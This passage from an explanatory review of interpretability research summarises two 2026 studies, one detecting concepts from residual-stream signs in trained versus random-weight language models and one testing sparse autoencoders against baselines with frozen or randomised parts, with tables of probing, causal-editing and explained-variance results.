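Some measures do collapse on untrained networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, June 2026) looks for concepts without an autoencoder, using only the sign of each number in the residual stream. For a concept such as animals, it takes a list of about 50 words and checks whether some position in the stream tends to have the same sign for all of them. A position that is positive for 90% of the animal words and 40% of the other words in the vocabulary scores (1 + 0.9 − 0.4)/2 = 0.75, which is also the paper's threshold for a detectable concept. A position that doesn't distinguish the two groups scores 0.5.

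They repeated the search on models with random weights:

| Model | Average score, trained | Average score, random | Concepts found in the random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

The search found all 175 concepts in the trained Qwen and Gemma models. A second search, which starts without word lists, found nothing in the random Qwen and Gemma models and one candidate out of 200 in Mistral. That candidate grouped words such as "widely", "itched" and "installed", which have nothing obvious in common.

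This doesn't contradict Heap and colleagues. An untrained network gives "dog" and "cat" unrelated random numbers, so nothing groups them as animals, but each word still has its own numbers. A search for concepts that span 50 words should therefore fail, while an autoencoder can still find features for single words. Together, the results fit the idea that the describable features of random networks come from the tokens. But Nalagatla and colleagues use a different method and score, so their result doesn't show that autoencoder metrics could distinguish trained networks from untrained ones.

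### Random parts inside the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the autoencoder instead. The frozen decoder version leaves the feature directions at their random starting values, and the frozen encoder version does the same for the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. The soft-frozen decoder version lets the directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

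The abstract reports that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Causal editing copies feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that changes nothing gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

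These are the results for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| No information or no edit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

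No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on both tasks. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but is barely better than no edit on causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing but does worse on probing. Across all models and layers, the trained autoencoder scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. The interpretability score also fell with the frozen encoder, where only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

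The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline but also the least random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough for a learned component three quarters as large as the random one. Its encoder also trains freely. The baseline's success shows that an autoencoder can score well without finding the network's true directions exactly, but it doesn't show that random features score well.

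Causal editing hardly works as a test on layer 19 of the same model. Every version, trained or frozen, scores between 0.491 and 0.512, close to the score for making no edit. The scores are probably similar because none of the edits had much effect.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data built from known directions. The data had 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. When all the directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. The other three types found almost none but explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71%. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. TopK's advantage did not carry over to the real language model, where its frozen versions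 again came close to the fully trained one.
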